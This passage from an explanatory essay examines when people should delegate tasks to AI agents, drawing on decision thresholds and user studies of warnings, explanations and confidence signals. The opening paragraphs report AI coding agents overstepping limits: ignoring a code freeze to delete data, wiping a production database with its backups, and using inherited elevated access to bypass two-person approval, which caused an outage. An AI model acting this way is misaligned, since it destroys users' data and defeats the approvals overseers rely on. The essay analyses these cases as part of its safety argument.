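The founder found out about the deletion only after it was complete. The agent then honestly reported that it had acted "without permission", but the report came too late to prevent the deletion.

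The freeze failed to stop the agent because it was only an instruction. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, whereas a real barrier would make the action impossible. A deletion can be undone only if a copy survives. In a later incident, a coding agent running in the program Cursor deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to react.

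Reviewing a plan probably wouldn't have helped the founder, because a plan that respected the freeze would have looked correct and given no hint of the deletion. With an approval prompt for the destructive command, the founder could have refused it, but only if they were still reading prompts carefully. Denying the agent permission to change the live database would have prevented the deletion even if the founder wasn't paying attention.

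Approval steps can also fail before anyone sees a prompt. An agent may skip the step, the system may not require one for the action that matters, or the agent may have access that bypasses it. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to live systems, but when an engineer assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug, Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule. It deleted the system it was working on to recreate it, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

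## When do these signals make delegation safer, and when do they only raise confidence?

Approval prompts often fail to stop wrong actions, so safety depends a lot on the user's earlier decision to delegate. A signal makes delegation safer only if it improves the user's choice of what to delegate.

### A rule for deciding what to delegate

Suppose the user gains *G* when the agent succeeds and loses *L* when it fails, and a task the user keeps counts as zero. If the user expects success with probability *p*, delegating pays on average when

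*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the user should delegate when *p* is above 0.8.

The agent in the earlier example succeeds on 95% of calendar edits and 60% of refund claims. With these values, delegating a calendar edit is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 on average, and delegating a refund claim is worth 0.60 − 0.40 × 4 = −1. The table shows how three users do if the two kinds of task are equally common.

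| What the user expects | What they delegate | Average payoff per task |
|---|---|---|
| 77.5% on every task, the true overall rate | Nothing | 0 |
| 85% on every task, after reading "expert agent" | Everything | −0.125 |
| 95% on calendar edits and 60% on refund claims, after reading a description that separates them | Calendar edits | +0.375 |

The "expert" label makes the second user more confident and worse off. Knowing the true overall rate protects the first user from failed refund claims but also leads that user to give up the calendar edits.

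A user who knows which task is safer would still delegate both if both expectations are above the threshold, as with 99% and 82%. Separating the tasks also matters less when failures do little harm. If a failure loses only as much as a success gains, the threshold falls to 50% and the user should delegate everything anyway.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates losses caused by relying on an AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart. If a user delegates a random half of all tasks, the amount is right in this example, but the average payoff is −0.0625 because half of the delegated tasks are refund claims. A study that measured only how often people delegate would miss this problem.

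The threshold also depends on how well the user would do the task themselves. Biswas and colleagues describe a classic model in which people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. Suppose the same gains and losses apply when the user does the task, and delegating saves effort worth 0.5. A user who succeeds on 90% of their own refund claims should delegate if the agent succeeds on more than 80%. For a user who succeeds on only 60%, the threshold is 50%, so the same accurate success rate can justify delegating for one user and not for the other.

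### What a useful signal needs

The calendar and refund example suggests four conditions for a signal to improve delegation:

- It differs between tasks. A signal that raises every expectation equally can move the first user only from delegating nothing to delegating everything.
- It tracks outcomes. If the description swapped the two success rates, the third user would delegate only the refund claims and average −0.5 per task, which is worse than the result with the "expert" label.
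- It arrives before the action, or while the user can still undo it. If undoing a failed claim cuts the loss from 4 to 0.5, the threshold falls to about 33% and refund claims become worth delegating.
- The user can act on it. If the application can only turn the agent on or off for all tasks, the third user's best choice is to turn it off, and the payoff falls from 0.375 to 0.

The experiments below test parts of this list. In most of them, people took advice from an AI. In one, AI systems could also answer quiz questions on a team's behalf, but none of the systems acted on anyone's accounts.

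### Warnings that apply to everything

A general warning is the same for every task, so users can't learn from it which tasks are risky. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested such a warning and two other changes to AI advice with 400 Americans. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that participants often saw bad advice as well as good.

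One group saw the advice unchanged. A second also saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the information because the model might lack context. A third saw the words the model had been less sure of highlighted. The fourth had to work out the recommended answer from the reasoning. The table shows how often people adopted the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
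|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also tended to follow less of the correct advice. Neither method significantly improved the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, the ratio between following correct and wrong advice.

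The disclaimer did improve that ratio. This was the only significant improvement in 12 comparisons across the two tasks, so it could be due to chance. The disclaimer was identical on correct and wrong advice, so if the effect is real, it probably came from people checking the reasoning themselves, which users can't do before delegating a refund claim.

None of the changes improved the ratio for the jars. People mostly relied less on all the advice, whether or not it was helpful. When the advice left out the final calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%.

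Relying less on all advice, whether correct or wrong, can still be worthwhile when failures do serious harm. Suppose following correct advice gains 1 point, following wrong advice loses 4, and half the advice is correct. At the rates in the table, people who saw unchanged advice would average −0.79 per question, and those who saw highlighting would average −0.50. But someone who ignored all the advice would average 0, which is better than either. So a warning can reduce losses by making people follow less advice, without helping them tell which advice is correct.

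People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had chosen well. On the logic questions, it rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. But among people who followed advice with the disclaimer, confidence rose less when the advice was wrong.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to systems such as customer-service chatbots and concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial they cite, a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice. In another study, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false AI-generated claims.

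Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only reliance, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people weren't sceptical, didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Companies may also weaken their own warnings by promoting the same system as reliable.

### Telling people where the AI fails

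Blanchard and colleagues consider information about where an AI tends to fail more promising than general warnings. They cite an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues described an AI's performance on particular groups of cases. Blanchard and colleagues say these descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance in all three tasks, but the original results are weaker than that.

All participants who had the AI's help read that it was 90% accurate. For 20 of the 30 cases, it was right 95% of the time. The other ten came from two groups, and it was right only 40% of the time on one and 20% on the other. Some participants saw a description of this lower accuracy whenever one of these ten cases appeared.

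People who had the AI with the descriptions spotted fake reviews and identified birds significantly more accurately than people without an AI. They did not do significantly better on satellite images, which people already classified with about 90% accuracy unaided. The overall difference between having the AI with and without the descriptions was not statistically significant in any of the three tasks.

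The clearest benefit was for two kinds of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. Seeing the AI's answer without a description made people less accurate than having no AI, and adding the description prevented this. The description varied between cases and matched the AI's performance, and people saw it before answering. They could also look at the bird themselves.

For fake reviews, people did no better on the cases with descriptions, even though the information was just as accurate. The AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and because there were only two possible answers, choosing the opposite of its answer would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI. Someone deciding whether to delegate has the simpler option of keeping the task.

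The descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. So a signal can improve some decisions without changing how users feel about the system. An "expert" label, however, can raise ratings even when no decisions improve.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation is specific to one answer, unlike a general warning, but it may not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model. The researchers prepared the model's answers, half of which were wrong, and varied whether each came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

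| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence in own final answer when the model was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5.43 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 5.61 |

The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the high rates of agreement with wrong answers don't apply to ordinary questions. Comparisons between the rows are more informative.

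Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model, whether its answers were right or wrong. When the model was wrong and gave no sources, adding an explanation lowered people's accuracy from 22% to 17% and raised their confidence by about half a point.

When answers came without an explanation, sources made participants more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so they could contradict the model when it was wrong, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, participants were right 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they hadn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference.

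Some explanations contradicted themselves. One answer stated that over two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so other differences between the questions could have contributed to the gap.

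In this experiment, people saw the explanations and sources alongside an answer they could still reject. When an agent gives a source only in its closing message, the source comes too late to affect the decision to delegate. If the agent linked to the shop's returns policy before filing a refund claim, the user could check the rules and decide whether to go ahead, though the experiment suggests that many users wouldn't open the link.

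### Deciding before and after seeing an answer

People use different signals when they delegate than when they judge an answer they can see. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both decisions in the same people. They ran a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI systems. Over 24 matches, they recorded 387 decisions about whether to delegate and 1,440 about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

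In the first type of question, any human or AI player could interrupt with an answer as the moderator read out clues. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong one before the end of the question lost five and barred the whole team from answering. Teams could not review an AI's answer first, but between questions they could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so leaving it unmuted was a form of delegation.

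Counting only points, an AI was worth leaving on if it was right at least a third of the time. The actual threshold was higher because a wrong answer also stopped human teammates from answering.

An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted AIs more often on subjects where the AIs were weaker, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and Gor and colleagues estimate that teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. When an AI answered first and got it wrong, though, the researchers could not know whether a human would have answered correctly.

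Teams muted an AI later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases, at the ideal moment in 9% and too early in 18%. In these 20-question games, the early mutes came almost ten questions too soon on average. Muting late can be reasonable, since a team without perfect foresight has to see some mistakes first. One team asked to mute its AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ.

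The preprint also reports that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, but this doesn't fit its other figures. If 73% of mutes were at least one question late, the average could be at most about one question early. The evidence that teams usually muted too late is therefore more reliable than the reported average.

An AI's recent record met the four conditions fairly well. It could differ between AIs and subjects, it gave teams some information about future answers, it was available before the next question, and teams could mute an AI. But muting an AI for one weak subject also silenced it on any other subjects that came up later in the game. Gor and colleagues recommend separate controls for each topic. Teams also saw results within minutes, while someone who delegates refund claims may wait weeks for them.

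In the second type of question, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. One of the researchers used recordings to judge what had guided each team when it reconsidered its answer. Agreement from the AIs guided 54.8% of decisions and the team's own knowledge guided 35.0%. Explanations guided only 4.4% and confidence scores 2.2%.

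Teams had good reason to ignore the confidence scores. When humans and AIs disagreed, choosing by stated confidence was barely better than chance. Different people had built the AIs, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. The scores did not predict outcomes well enough to be useful, even though they differed between answers, arrived in time and were easy to act on.

The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers. In the published version of the study, teams missed 3.7% of opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and wrong AI answers misled them in 1.5% of cases. The preprint gives slightly higher figures.

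Underreliance was much worse when one AI agreed with a team's wrong first answer, and teams then failed to adopt the correct answer 60.7% of the time. The low overall rate of underreliance implies that this figure comes from few cases, but it shows that agreement, though often useful, can reinforce a mistake.

When the two AIs disagreed, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. The teams were motivated experts who got repeated feedback, and the organisers had designed the questions to expose the different weaknesses of humans and AIs. People handing over unfamiliar tasks may improve much less.

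### When accurate trust does more harm

Better information can increase the total harm an agent causes, even if every user's expectations are accurate. Suppose a user has 100 calendar edits and 100 refund claims, and delegates a type of task only if the agent succeeds at it at least 80% of the time. When the agent's success rate on refund claims is 60%, the user delegates only the edits. If the developer raises that rate to 85% and describes the improvement honestly, the user correctly delegates the refund claims too, and about 15 of them are expected to fail.

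The agent's failures on this user's tasks rise from 5 to 20. The user's total payoff also rises, from 75 to 100, so delegating more is the right choice for them. Total failures may rise or fall, depending on how well the user handled refund claims before. They rise from 15 to 20 if the user used to fail on 10 of the 100 claims, but fall from 25 to 20 if the user used to fail on 20.

The user's threshold also leaves out losses to other people. Suppose each of the agent's failed claims causes the shop's staff a loss of 3, on the same scale as the user's gains and losses, while the user's own failed claims cause the staff no loss. The 15 failures then cause the staff a total loss of 45, more than the 25 the user gains. The overall result would be worse even if everyone involved had accurate expectations.

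Users may also delegate tasks with higher stakes. Suppose an agent wastes the user's money on 5% of purchases, and the user trusts it only with purchases of $100. The developer cuts the failure rate to 2%, and the user starts delegating purchases of $1,000. The expected loss per 100 purchases rises from $500 to $2,000. This can happen even if the user judges the agent's reliability correctly, as with users who check less after error reports improve.

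In Pochampally and colleagues' OpenClaw study, students tended to agree after five tasks that they would be comfortable using the agent only in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or another low-risk setting (4.00 out of 5). They agreed more strongly that they would use it in future with the right safeguards (4.45). Better safeguards might therefore lead them to try it with real accounts, where mistakes could do more harm. But these were stated intentions, and the study did not track what the students did later.

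None of these studies measured total harm. To measure it, researchers would need to record how many tasks people delegate, how much harm each failure causes, and whether people's expectations are accurate. Limits on what the agent can do would also help, because they work even when users delegate more. If the purchasing agent could spend no more than $100 at a time, the improvement would cut the expected loss per 100 purchases from $500 to $200.
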